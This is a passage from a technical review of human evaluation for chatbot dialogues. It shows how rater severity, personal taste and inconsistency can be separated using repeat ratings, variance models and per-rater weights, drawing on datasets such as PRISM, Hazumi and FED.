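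They also recommend outside raters for the more objective qualities. When raters judged whether a chatbot contradicted itself, the average gap between chatbots was only 0.13 in the interlocutors' scores but at least 0.31 in every outside group's. People may miss contradictions while chatting, or may not mind them.

In the study, students were happy to talk to chatbots, but despite repeated attempts, the researchers could hire only eight just to read and score conversations. Raters who have to score hundreds of dialogues may be easier to keep if they also get to talk to the chatbots.

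### Can outsiders tell what an interlocutor liked?

If the aim is to predict what a user enjoys, the user's own score is the obvious one to collect. Outside raters are not very good at judging how someone else felt, though they are more convenient because any number of them can score the same conversation.

Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023) tested this on Hazumi in *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*. Sixty people chatted with the animated character, which a hidden human operator controlled, for 15 to 20 minutes about subjects such as travel and films. Straight afterwards, they watched a video of themselves and scored their enjoyment of each exchange from 1 to 7. Five outsiders watched the same video and scored how much the participant seemed to enjoy each exchange.

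The correlation between a participant's scores and the outsiders' mean scores averaged 0.43 but ranged from 0.01 to 0.79. A habit of scoring high or low can't explain the low values, because the researchers calculated each correlation within one participant's conversation, where such a habit has no effect. The outsiders couldn't tell how some participants felt. They also disagreed with one another slightly less about participants who described themselves as agreeable (a correlation of −0.26), perhaps because agreeable people show their feelings more. Disagreement among these outsiders is therefore weak evidence of their own tastes.

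After the conversation, participants and outsiders also answered 18 questions about rapport, such as whether the dialogue was boring or friendly. Over 155 conversations, their average answers correlated at 0.34. Severity could explain some of this disagreement, since each participant answered about only one conversation and might be a generous scorer. Komatani and colleagues add that outsiders seemed to judge on a simple impression of good or bad. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in the outsiders' answers and 48% in the participants'. But the outsiders' answers were averaged over five people, which removes much of the individual variation, so the real difference is probably smaller.

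*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* examined whether users like a chatbot more when it talks like them. Thirty-nine people held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, half about an emotional experience and half about an encyclopedia topic. How much they liked a conversation correlated strongly with how similar they found the chatbot's style to their own (0.75 for the emotional conversations and 0.67 for the others). For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders also gave scores, imagining they were the user. Their average similarity score correlated at −0.28 with the user's in the emotional conversations and at 0.01 in the others.

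In one conversation, a user described preparing to file taxes, and the chatbot replied with remarks like "Ah, cutting it close, huh?" The user rated similarity 2, while the outsiders' ratings averaged 4.33. The researchers suggest that the user started out more formally and noticed having to adapt, while the outsiders saw two speakers who ended up sounding alike.

This explanation is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. The three outsiders hardly agreed with one another about style (alphas of −0.07 and 0.09), so their average is unlikely to match any other person's view. The strong correlations in the users' own scores are also open to doubt, because the researchers pooled scores from many people. Users who mark everything high would produce a correlation between style and liking even if style made no difference to them. *Dialogue Evaluation Is Affected by How Raters Perceive Stylistic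 Similarity* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in English and Japanese data, which makes it less likely to be due to chance, but the same scoring habit could still explain it.

Part of the trouble is that outsiders in different studies answered different questions. Komatani and colleagues asked them how the participant felt. In the study of style, outsiders were asked to put themselves in the user's place. To learn Marta's taste from a conversation she only read, a researcher should ask how much she would have liked it herself, and make clear that she needn't guess what the user thought.

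### A panel that does both

The person who held a conversation is the best source on how much they enjoyed it, but each conversation has only one such person. One solution is to have a small panel hold conversations and then score each other's. Suppose each of five people holds 30 conversations, scores all 150, and scores 50 of them again a few weeks later. That produces 1,000 ratings and takes each person about 17 hours, at 15 minutes per conversation and 2.8 minutes per rating.

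Every dialogue then has one interlocutor's score and four outsiders' scores, and every person has been in both roles. The team can check whether Owen minds personal questions as much when he reads them as when he answers them. If he minds them only when answering, a metric trained on his outsider scores would predict his enjoyment badly.

### Public datasets that keep rater identity

Collecting all this from scratch is expensive, so it helps to know how close existing datasets come to providing it. Zhang and colleagues released the Community Alignment dataset. The entries for Hazumi describe the two versions in which participants scored their own conversations, which Komatani and Okada (2020) document in *Osaka University Multimodal Dialogue Corpus Hazumi: Overview (In-Person Version)*.

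| Requirement | PRISM | Community Alignment | Hazumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes, for interlocutors and outsiders |
| Amount per rater | Median of 6 conversations | Median of 26 conversations | One conversation per interlocutor, scored exchange by exchange |
| Several raters on the same material | No | At least 10 people on 2,582 prompts | Five outsiders and the interlocutor |
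| Same rater, same dialogue, twice | None described | None described | None described |
| Sub-ratings | Only for the favourite first reply | No, but written reasons for 44% of choices | 18 questions about rapport |
| Attention checks | None described | Yes | None described |

Another dataset, DICES (2023), has several raters for each conversation and includes their demographics, but its ratings cover only safety, so it can't show whether a rater likes a chatty or an inquisitive chatbot.

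Community Alignment is the best starting point for modelling many individuals, because it has the most data per person and a good deal of overlap between raters. However, the overlap is limited to the first turn, after which raters wrote their own messages and the conversations diverged. Raters also chose one reply out of four instead of scoring them, which avoids differences in severity but doesn't record how strongly they felt. PRISM records strength of preference, but its models had instructions to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so it is of little use for studying taste in length.

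Hazumi is the only one of the three in which both interlocutors and outsiders scored the same whole conversations, and researchers have used it to try to predict the interlocutors' scores. The outsiders' enjoyment scores are poorly suited to studying their own taste, since they describe somebody else's feelings. The five outsiders also scored, for every exchange, whether they would change the subject or stay with it if they were the system, and these less prominent scores may be more useful.

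None of the three can separate taste from inconsistency without new ratings. Hazumi nearly collected repeat ratings when its 29 participants returned, but they held a new conversation. If they had also watched the recording of their first conversation and answered the 18 rapport questions about it again, the project would have had one repeat set of ratings from each participant.

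## Separating taste from severity and inconsistency

A team can estimate how much of the disagreement is taste once several people have scored the same dialogues and scored some of them twice. It breaks each score into parts and works out how much each part varies.

### A model of one score

The model adds up five terms:

score = grand mean + severity + shared quality + taste + inconsistency

The grand mean is the average of all the scores. Severity is how far a rater's average lies above or below the grand mean, and shared quality is how far a dialogue's average across raters lies above or below it. Subtracting these three terms from a score leaves taste, which statisticians call a rater-by-dialogue interaction, and inconsistency.

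Suppose the grand mean is 3.5, Owen's average is half a point lower, and the cello conversation is of average quality. The first three terms then predict a rating of 3.0. Owen gave it a 2, so taste and inconsistency together account for the one-point difference.

With many scores, a team can measure the size of each part by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the parts are independent of one another, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. Take a large panel with these invented figures:

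| Part of the score | Variance |
|---|---|
| Shared quality | 0.40 |
| Severity | 0.30 |
| Taste | 0.20 |
| Inconsistency | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 |

### What repeat ratings add

If every rater scores every dialogue once, the team can estimate severity from the raters' averages and shared quality from the dialogues' averages. The remaining variance is 0.30, and the team can't separate it into taste and inconsistency from the scores alone. Raters with strong, stable tastes could produce the same figure as very careless raters with no personal tastes.

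The correlation between two raters doesn't separate taste from inconsistency either. Severity doesn't affect it, which leaves a variance of 0.70 in each rater's scores. Only 0.40 of that, the part for shared quality, is common to both raters. Their correlation is therefore 0.40/0.70 = 0.57, however the other 0.30 divides between taste and inconsistency.

A rater's first and second scores for the same dialogues have both shared quality and her taste in common, so they correlate at 0.60/0.70 = 0.86. The gap between 0.57 and 0.86 is due to taste. If nobody had stable tastes, a rater would agree with herself no better than with a stranger:

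| Taste | Inconsistency | Correlation between two raters | Correlation of one rater with herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The team can also calculate inconsistency directly. Subtracting a rater's second score for a dialogue from her first cancels out everything else, and half the variance of these differences is the inconsistency. Subtracting that 0.10 from the 0.30 leaves 0.20 for taste.

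Repeat ratings also give a better estimate of how much Owen's taste affects his score for the cello conversation. After one score, the best guess is that taste explains two-thirds of his one-point shortfall, because taste makes up two-thirds of the unexplained variance. If he gives the conversation another 2 a month later, the best guess rises to 0.8 of a point.

The panel suggested earlier, in which five people score 150 conversations and rescore 50 each, would estimate the taste variance with a standard error of only about 0.02. The standard error for the severity variance would be about 0.2, because the team would have only five personal averages to compare. With a severity variance of 0.30, that estimate would be nearly useless.

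Psychologists call this approach generalizability theory. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a tutorial in which the raters are mostly language models and the data are simulated. The first stage, a G-study, estimates the variances. The second, a D-study, uses them to predict how reliable the average would be with a different number of raters. For the example panel, the predictions are:

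| Raters per dialogue | Reliability for ranking dialogues | Reliability for the exact score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Severity counts as error only in the last column, because it cancels out of a ranking when the same people score every dialogue.

Kishore mainly warns against relying on repeats alone. In the simulation, a language model with a fixed prompt gave almost the same scores every time it ran (alphas of 0.91 to 0.94), but its reliability was only 0.74 for ranking texts as other suitable models and prompts would. Running it five times raised this to 0.78, while running three different models once each raised it to 0.87. Similarly, Owen's consistency doesn't show that anyone agrees with him.

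The team also has to decide whether its raters represent a larger population. If the five people on the panel are a sample of future users, their tastes add error to the average. If they are the only people who will ever use the chatbot, their tastes are part of what the team wants to know, and the reliability of their average ranking, calculated from the same ratings, rises from 0.87 to 0.96.

### A tested case: attractive faces

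Photographs are much quicker to score twice than conversations, so research on faces has better data. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, had people rate the attractiveness of faces from 1 to 7, then rate them all again a week later. In three experiments, two people's ratings correlated at 0.31 to 0.43 on average, while one person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.74.

| Share of the variance | 31 people, 77 faces | 31 people of three ethnic groups, 60 faces | 100 people, 54 faces |
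|---|---|---|---|
| Shared view of the face | 34.0% | 26.3% | 32.9% |
| Taste | 32.7% | 33.3% | 25.8% |
| Severity | 12.6% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| Inconsistency | 18.2% | 21.9% | 19.2% |

Most of the small remainder came from people who were harsher or more generous in one session than in the other. This suggests that a rater's severity isn't perfectly fixed, and a correlation between first and second scores won't show the change.

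Personal taste and shared opinion mattered about equally in judgments of faces, although psychologists had widely believed that people mostly agree about them. Hönekopp traces the mistake to a misreading of Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of a panel's average. With 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10, alpha is still 0.90. Chatbot ratings are easy to misread in the same way. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in AI replies, reports that preferences estimated from random halves of its human data correlated at about 0.97. The paper rightly presents this as evidence that the overall preferences are reproducible, not as a ceiling on human performance.

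Hönekopp also found that taste's share depends heavily on which faces are in the study. Taste made up 84% of the stable differences between faces with middling average ratings, but only 35% among the most and least attractive faces. The variance due to taste was similar in both sets (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance of the shared view rose from 0.13 to 1.26.

How important taste seems depends on which chatbots a team compares. Taste will seem to dominate in a test of four good systems, but adding a terrible one will make it seem trivial. In the example panel, taste makes up a third of the stable variance between dialogues. If the dialogues were more alike, so that the variance from shared quality fell to 0.05, that share would rise to 80% with no change in anyone's preferences. Teams should therefore report the taste variance itself as well as its share.

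The balance between personal and shared opinion also depends on the question raters are asked. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that personal differences outweigh shared opinion for complex judgements such as trustworthiness, but not for directly visible qualities such as masculinity. Asking for yes-or-no answers also increased the shared part. Rating a conversation overall seems more like judging trustworthiness than masculinity, but we can't infer the percentages for chatbots from those for faces.

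### How well a metric can possibly do

No metric can predict inconsistency, and a universal metric can't predict taste either, so its highest possible correlation with the ratings is lower than that of a metric fitted to individual raters. If a metric predicts some parts of a score perfectly and the rest not at all, its correlation with the score is the square root of the predicted parts' share of the variance.

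One rater's scores in the example have a variance of 0.70. A perfect universal metric captures only the shared quality, so its correlation with those scores can be at most √(0.40/0.70) = 0.76. A perfect personalised metric also captures the rater's taste, which raises the limit to √(0.60/0.70) = 0.93.

Suppose the team instead compares the universal metric with the average of five raters' scores. Averaging cuts the variance from taste and inconsistency to a fifth, from 0.30 to 0.06, and raises the ceiling to √(0.40/0.46) = 0.93. A universal metric can therefore look nearly perfect in an ordinary validation study and still miss much of what each user thinks.

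The ceiling of 0.76 is also higher than the correlation of 0.57 between two raters. Marta's scores predict Owen's less well than a perfect universal metric would, because hers include her own taste and inconsistency. A metric could therefore predict raters better than they predict one another and still be well below its ceiling, without having learned anything about individuals.

Researchers who study recommendation systems call the limit set by users' inconsistency the "magic barrier" and usually measure it as an error rather than a correlation. In the example, even a perfect personalised metric has a typical error of √0.10, or 0.32 points. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) argues that the barrier is itself uncertain, and that the ranking of systems close to it would change each time users rated the same items again. A small difference between two excellent metrics may therefore be due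 only to users' inconsistency.

### How consistently people judge AI replies

The example's correlation of 0.86 between a rater's first and second scores is invented, and real judgements of AI replies may be much less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

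| First answer | Preferred the same reply again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The researchers tested their metric only on the "much better" judgements because the others were so unstable. That is sensible, but the sample is too small to show that strong preferences are steadier, since the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11. The researchers also counted an answer of "about the same" on the second occasion as a change, although moving from "slightly better" to a tie is hardly a reversal.

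These figures give a rough ceiling on how accurately a metric can predict a person's choices. Suppose she picks the reply she prefers with the same probability, *p*, every time. Ignoring ties, she makes the same choice twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.68 when *p* is 0.80, so a perfect personalised metric would predict her choice 80% of the time. But if she is certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, the same repeat rate gives a ceiling of only 68%. The true ceiling is probably between the two.

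By the same reasoning, the ceiling for "much better" judgements is between 74% and 85%. The researchers' metric predicted 72.8% of these judgements, compared with 59.6% for a language-model judge. The metric may therefore have little room for improvement, or as much as about 12 points. More repeats would narrow the range, but only if the team also learned which pairs people were unsure about. Collecting three or four judgements of the same pair would help identify those pairs.

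Raters may also change their answer because they find both replies acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes the set of answers a rater would accept from the single answer they give when they have to choose one. If Marta would accept either of two replies, forcing her to choose makes her indifference look like inconsistency. Letting raters mark every acceptable reply avoids this.

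*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found much steadier judgements. Raters scored how similar two AI replies were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the replies in the opposite order. Every repeat score was within one point of the first. Raters agreed with one another most on similarity of form, while their judgements of similarity in meaning and overall similarity were more subjective.

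Strong tastes would make consistent raters disagree, but differences in severity can also register as disagreement, depending on the measure. Such differences lower Krippendorff's alpha but not a correlation. In the example panel, the alpha would be about 0.40 even though two raters correlate at 0.57. Some of the raters who differed about similarity might likewise have agreed on which pairs were more alike but used different parts of the scale. They were also judging similarity rather than which reply they liked.

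PRISM had no planned repeat ratings, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 pairs with identical text and attributed 25 of them to "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no real opinion. They had selected the pairs for being at least 15 points apart, so these 44 can't show how common the problem is. The setting may also explain some of the changes. PRISM's participants scored opening replies from several models side by side, and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" could reasonably get a higher score next to three worse greetings than next to three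 better ones. If the rater's standard shifted with the comparison in this way, that is a reason to repeat the whole screen and not just one reply.

Still, the "Hello" scores show that people give a rating even when they don't care. In a dataset full of greetings, raters would seem to have no stable tastes even if they did, because their tastes don't apply to greetings.

Repeated ratings may not show that raters interpret a criterion differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they can both be consistent, and the variance model will count the difference as taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or other analyses to find such cases.

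Weighting raters by their consistency is still fairer than weighting them by their agreement with the majority. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people want from a robot, had every participant judge the same 20 scenarios twice and gave more weight to those who repeated their choices. Under this rule, Owen keeps his full weight if he dislikes personal questions both times. Someone who always ticks the first box would also keep full weight, so the team still needs attention checks.

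Dropping inconsistent raters can also shift the average in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, another dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI were. The less consistent half gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The link between inconsistency and lower scores conflicts with the model's assumption that severity and inconsistency are independent. Part of the link may come from the scale, though, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

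### What a rater's average earns in pooled data

Severity has no effect on correlations within one rater's scores, but researchers often put everybody's scores into one list before calculating a correlation. Severity then becomes something a metric can predict. The own-habit baseline, which always predicts a rater's average and never looks at the dialogue, gets a correlation of √(0.30/1.00) = 0.55 in the example. For comparison:

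| What the metric knows perfectly | Correlation, all raters pooled | Correlation within one rater | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's average | 0.55 | None | 0.84 |
| Shared quality | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Shared quality and the rater's average | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Shared quality, the rater's average and taste | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

A researcher who adds the rater's identity to a universal metric could report the jump from 0.63 to 0.84 as a success for personalisation, even though the metric has learned only which raters are harsh. It still ranks the dialogues in the same order for Marta and Owen. The correlation within each rater shows this, because it stays at 0.76.

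Learning severity cuts the typical error from 0.77 to 0.55 points. This helps predict the exact rating Owen will give, but not decide which of two replies to show him.

### Taking severity out of the scores

The simplest correction is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. A harsh rater's 3 and a generous rater's 5 can then both become +1, which means one standard deviation above that rater's average.

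Subtracting each rater's average removes the severity variance of 0.30. Shared quality, taste and inconsistency then make up 57%, 29% and 14% of the remaining variance. The subtraction does not change the correlation between two raters, and Owen still dislikes the personal questions that Marta approves of.

Dividing by each rater's standard deviation is riskier. It helps if one person uses the whole scale and another uses only 3 and 4 for the same range of opinions. But a person with strong likes and dislikes also has widely spread scores, and dividing makes their preferences look as mild as everyone else's. Dividing also magnifies small, careless differences in the scores of someone who gives almost everything a 4.

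Standardising works badly when people score only a few dialogues, because a low average may reflect bad dialogues instead of a harsh rater. *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov and Miller, 2018) used a more cautious method called Bayesian calibration. In the study, 41 people held 201 conversations in total, either with another person or with a chatbot that used one of three methods for choosing its words. They scored each conversation from 1 to 4, and some were clearly more generous than others.

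In Kulikov and Miller's model, an observed score is the system's quality plus the rater's bias plus noise. The prior for each rater's bias has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes small biases more likely than large ones. The model estimates the biases and the systems' qualities together, so a rater who scored only a few conversations gets a smaller correction than their raw average would suggest.

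Suppose a rater in the example panel averages one point below the grand mean on five dialogues that nobody else scored. Standardising would treat the whole point as severity. A Bayesian estimate using the panel's variances would put her severity at −0.68 and attribute the rest to the dialogues, her taste and chance.

Calibration changed Kulikov and Miller's results noticeably:

| System | Raw average | Calibrated score |
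|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Human partner | 3.62 | 3.37 |

The two kinds of beam search swapped ranks, but their calibrated scores differ by only 0.03 and each has an uncertainty of about 0.25, so neither order is reliable. Greedy search fell further behind, which suggests that its raters had been generous.

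*Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2019) applied the same kind of calibration to 1,516 dialogues from 332 people, an average of fewer than five each. This works for comparing systems, but it can't reveal taste. The model has no term for how a particular rater reacts to a particular dialogue, so Owen's objection to the cello conversation counts as noise.

Kawakami and Suzuki (2026) make a similar criticism in *異なる評価基準が混在したリッカート尺度の正規化手法*, a Japanese study of hotel reviews: standardising uses only a reviewer's average and spread, and models of severity reduce a reviewer to a single number. In one of their examples, a guest complains about noisy neighbours and a dirty room but gives the hotel a 5, while a language model given only the review predicts a 2. Kawakami and Suzuki instead describe each reviewer by a table of how often each actual score occurs with each predicted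 score.

Their correction matched the target score for 68% of reviews, compared with 55% for a method that used only the reviewer's average. But the target was the language model's own guess, so the result doesn't show that the corrected scores are closer to what the guests felt. The biggest errors were on reviews like the one above, where the text doesn't match the score.

### Is a generous rater easier to please?

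These corrections all treat severity as a habit in using the scale, but a person with a low average might actually like the dialogues less. Hönekopp describes someone who ranks three faces in the same order as everybody else but scores each one two points lower. She may find the faces as attractive as the others do and use the scale more strictly, or she may find them less attractive and would rather stay home than date any of them.

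In the largest of the three experiments, Hönekopp measured how long people looked at each face before scoring it. People looked longer at attractive faces. Those who gave higher scores on average tended to look longer overall, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.31. This suggests that severity partly reflects how much raters like what they see, although the relationship is weak. Careful people might also be both slower and more generous. A team testing chatbots could check whether raters with low averages end their conversations sooner or return less often.

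Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues asked in *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* whether personality explains people's scores. An experimental conversational agent at Amazon offered to tell users a story that included questions about what they would do, such as whether they would have checked on someone who looked sad. The researchers used the answers to score agreeableness and extraversion from 0 to 2. Users rated the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

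Among 195 users, more agreeable people gave higher ratings (coefficient 0.316, p = 0.02). The difference was about 0.6 points between the lowest and highest possible agreeableness scores. The coefficient for extraversion was 0.215, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). Together, the two traits explained only 4.5% of the variance in ratings.

The result could reflect severity, taste or neither. The analysis used one overall rating per user, and each user had a different conversation. Agreeable people may give everyone high marks, they may particularly enjoy a chatbot that tells stories, or they may have had better conversations because they cooperated more. Papangelis and colleagues think the first explanation is the most likely, which seems reasonable, but their data can't distinguish it from the other two.

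The sample makes this harder because only people who agreed to hear the story answered the personality questions, and they gave an average rating of 3.63, compared with 3.00 from those who declined. The measure of agreeableness was also rough, because it relied on two questions whose answers correlated only weakly in a pilot study (Cronbach's alpha of 0.42).

To find out, researchers would need agreeable and disagreeable people to score the same set of varied conversations. The effect would be a difference in severity if agreeable people scored all the conversations higher by about the same amount, and a difference in taste if they scored only the warm or talkative chatbots higher. Even then, two personality scores that explain 4.5% of the variance would be a poor substitute for a few dozen ratings from the person whose judgement the metric is meant to predict.

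### Finding some taste without repeats

Most datasets have no repeat ratings, but they can still reveal part of a rater's taste. A researcher can randomly split Owen's dialogues in half and check, in each half, how far his scores fall below the consensus when the chatbot asks personal questions. His scores on the other dialogues show how harsh he is in general. If the extra penalty for personal questions is about the same in both halves, inconsistency is an unlikely explanation, because random lapses wouldn't consistently lower his scores on the same kind of dialogue.

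*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) used a related test for judgements about emotional situations. Each participant answered 17 questions about each of 30 scenarios. The researchers calculated how each person's pattern of answers differed from that of others who rated the same scenario. These differences correlated at 0.66 between two halves of the data, and at about zero when the researchers shuffled the participants' identities. The differences between people were therefore stable. However, someone who always scores one of the 17 questions high would also produce this result, and that habit is closer to severity than to taste.

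Comparing split halves reveals only the preferences a researcher tests for. If personal questions account for half of the taste variance of 0.20, the other 0.10 still looks like noise until somebody tests the right feature or asks the raters to score the same dialogues again.

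## Estimating how much each rater cares about each quality

Marta and Owen would both give the cello conversation a 5 for inquisitiveness, but this quality raised her overall rating and lowered his. The simplest personalised metric is meant to capture such differences with one number, or weight, per quality. A researcher estimates how much each sub-rating raises or lowers Owen's overall rating, then uses these weights to predict how he would rate a new dialogue. This takes far less data than training a model from scratch, and anyone can read the weights.

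### From ratings to weights

The formula is a weighted sum:

predicted rating = rater's average + *w*₁ × (quality 1 − its average) + *w*₂ × (quality 2 − its average) + …

Suppose there are two qualities, inquisitiveness and usefulness, which both average 3, and the cello conversation scores 5 for inquisitiveness and 4 for usefulness. Owen's average overall rating is 3.0, and his weights are −0.6 for inquisitiveness and 0.5 for usefulness, so his predicted rating is 3.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 2.3. Marta's average is 3.5 and her weights are 0.6 and 0.3, so her predicted rating is 3.5 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 5.0. Their actual ratings were 2 and 5.

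The average at the start of the formula accounts for each rater's severity, so the metric can rank dialogues differently for Marta and Owen only if their weights differ.

To build the metric:

1. Choose the qualities, including some that people probably disagree about. If half the raters like personal questions and half dislike them, the average weight is near zero, and a researcher who keeps only the qualities that predict the consensus will drop inquisitiveness.
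2. Have the rater give each dialogue an overall rating and sub-ratings.
3. Find the weights by multiple regression, which chooses the values that make the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings as small as possible in total.
4. If the rater has scored few dialogues, pull the weights towards the group's.
5. For a new dialogue, get sub-scores from an automatic metric, convert them to the rater's scale and put them into the formula.

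The last step is the risky one because Owen's weights describe how his overall rating follows from his own sub-ratings, but the metric has to apply them to a program's sub-scores. If the program scores usefulness a point too low, for example, his predicted ratings will be half a point too low. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025), which describes four metrics built for a competition, says that differences in score range and distribution between the training and test data may explain its results.

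A researcher can avoid the conversion by regressing Owen's overall ratings directly on the automatic sub-scores. The regression corrects the scale and gives little weight to sub-scores that are mostly noise, and Owen doesn't have to provide sub-ratings. But the weights become harder to interpret, since a small weight for humour might mean only that the program can't recognise jokes.

Weights are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale and on which other qualities are in the formula. Researchers who want to compare weights usually standardise the sub-ratings first to deal with differences in scale. In *評価の階層性に着目した雑談対話システム評価の分析*, a Japanese study of how people score chatbots, Tsuta and Yoshinaga warn that the score for one quality can depend on the score for another, which can lead to wrong conclusions. A conversation that makes no sense can hardly be deep, so a regression may attribute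 to shallowness the points that Owen took off for incoherence. Tsuta and Yoshinaga found that removing such dependence from their data could change whether two chatbots differed significantly.

### When a rater has scored few dialogues

Weights fitted to a few dozen dialogues are unreliable, and the usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each weight part of the way towards the group's average:

final weight = group weight + *s* × (own weight − group weight)

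The best value of *s* is *τ*² / (*τ*² + *SE*²), where *τ* is the standard deviation of people's true weights for that quality and *SE* is the standard error of this rater's estimate. If people hardly differ or the estimate is imprecise, *s* is close to 0 and the rater gets a weight close to the group's.

Suppose *τ* is 0.15 and the standard error is 0.12 with 125 dialogues:

| Dialogues the rater has scored | Standard error of a weight | Share of the rater's own departure kept |
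|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.24 | 27% |
| 125 | 0.12 | 61% |
| 500 | 0.06 | 86% |

A researcher can estimate *τ* from the variance of the raters' fitted weights, after subtracting the part that the standard errors explain. If nothing is left, there is no evidence that the raters weigh the quality differently, and every rater should get the same weight for it.

### Five researchers rate single replies

As early as 1997, a framework called PARADISE combined separate qualities into an estimate of user satisfaction. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) fitted the weights given to each quality separately for each rater and suggested using them for personalised metrics.

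Mehri and Eskenazi used dialogue researchers as raters instead of crowdworkers, partly because they wanted many ratings from a few people so that they could examine individual differences. They took 60 excerpts from conversations about assigned facts, each with six possible next replies, four written by a language model and two by people. Five researchers shared the work, with three scoring each reply, so each researcher scored about 216 replies. They rated whether the reply was understandable, natural and interesting, whether it fitted the conversation and whether it used the fact, and then gave it an overall rating from 1 to 5.

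One researcher's overall ratings depended most on whether a reply was natural, while another's depended more on whether it used the fact. All the researchers generally wanted replies to be natural, interesting and connected to what came before. Mehri and Eskenazi concluded that people define a good dialogue differently. They proposed adjusting the metric's weights to suit a particular person, but did not test this.

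The published weights make it hard to tell how large the differences were. Mehri and Eskenazi passed them through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 100%. This evens out the weights. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.1 differ by a factor of five, but their softmax shares differ by a factor of only 1.5. Even a quality that a rater ignored completely would get a share.

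The researchers also agreed closely with one another. Their overall ratings correlated at 0.72 on average, so a perfect universal metric could reach a correlation of about √0.72 = 0.85 with any one of them. That leaves little disagreement for personal taste to explain. However, they had discussed a trial round and revised the instructions before they started. The replies also had obvious differences in quality, with those written by people averaging 4.25 or higher and the model's averaging 2.76 or lower.

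A regression on the five sub-ratings predicted the overall ratings with a correlation of 0.97. Mehri and Eskenazi take this as evidence that the five qualities cover everything important. But the overall question began "Given your answers above", which encourages raters to add up their previous answers. Asking for the overall rating first would be a better test, although a rater who gives a 5 overall may then be generous with the sub-ratings.

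The correlation fell to 0.42 when Mehri and Eskenazi replaced the human sub-ratings with automatic ones from RoBERTa, a language model. On a second collection of conversations, the combined score had a correlation of 0.47, slightly below the 0.48 of one of its sub-scores. Those sub-scores are now out of date, but good weights still can't make up for poor sub-scores, and personal weights would have had the same problem.

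### Five columns of ratings for whole conversations

The other main dataset for this method, FED, comes from the same researchers. For *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) collected ratings of 124 conversations, 84 with the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku and 40 between two people. Five crowdworkers scored each conversation on ten qualities and overall. The dataset is named after the metric it was meant to test, which estimated how likely a language model was to answer a chatbot with remarks such as "That is really interesting!"

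Mehri and Eskenazi fitted one set of weights to all raters' ratings. Coherence, likability and understanding the user mattered most for whole conversations, and relevance, interest and fluency mattered most for single replies. The softmax shares for whole conversations range only from 8% to 12%, so they are weak evidence of how the qualities rank.

Researchers should also fit weights using ratings of the same kind of item they want to score. Meena's single replies had a higher average overall rating than human replies (4.19 versus 3.85), but its whole conversations had a lower one than human conversations (4.11 versus 4.60). A rater's weights for single replies may therefore be a poor guide to which conversations they enjoy.

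Kameyama and Komatani (2025), in *対話データにおける個人の評価傾向の違いの分析*, used FED to look for individual differences. They treated its five columns of ratings as five raters, labelled A to E. They also had GPT-4o score the conversations (they count 125, one more than Mehri and Eskenazi).

The overall ratings in any two columns correlated at only 0.21 to 0.48. Even 0.21 is more than chance would usually produce with 125 conversations, so Kameyama and Komatani's description of this as practically no correlation is too strong. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.45 to 0.64 with the individual columns and at 0.78 with their average.

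Any good universal metric would correlate more strongly with the average of all five columns than with a single column, so this gap doesn't show that GPT-4o has learned the average person's taste but fails to capture individual tastes. The average correlation between two columns is 0.34, so by the ceiling formula, a perfect universal metric would correlate at about √0.34 = 0.58 with one column and 0.85 with the average of all five. GPT-4o's correlations, 0.53 for a typical single column and 0.78 for the average of all five, are both about 92% of the maximum. It therefore has little left to gain as a universal metric on these data, and predicting one column better would mostly require using what is particular to that column.

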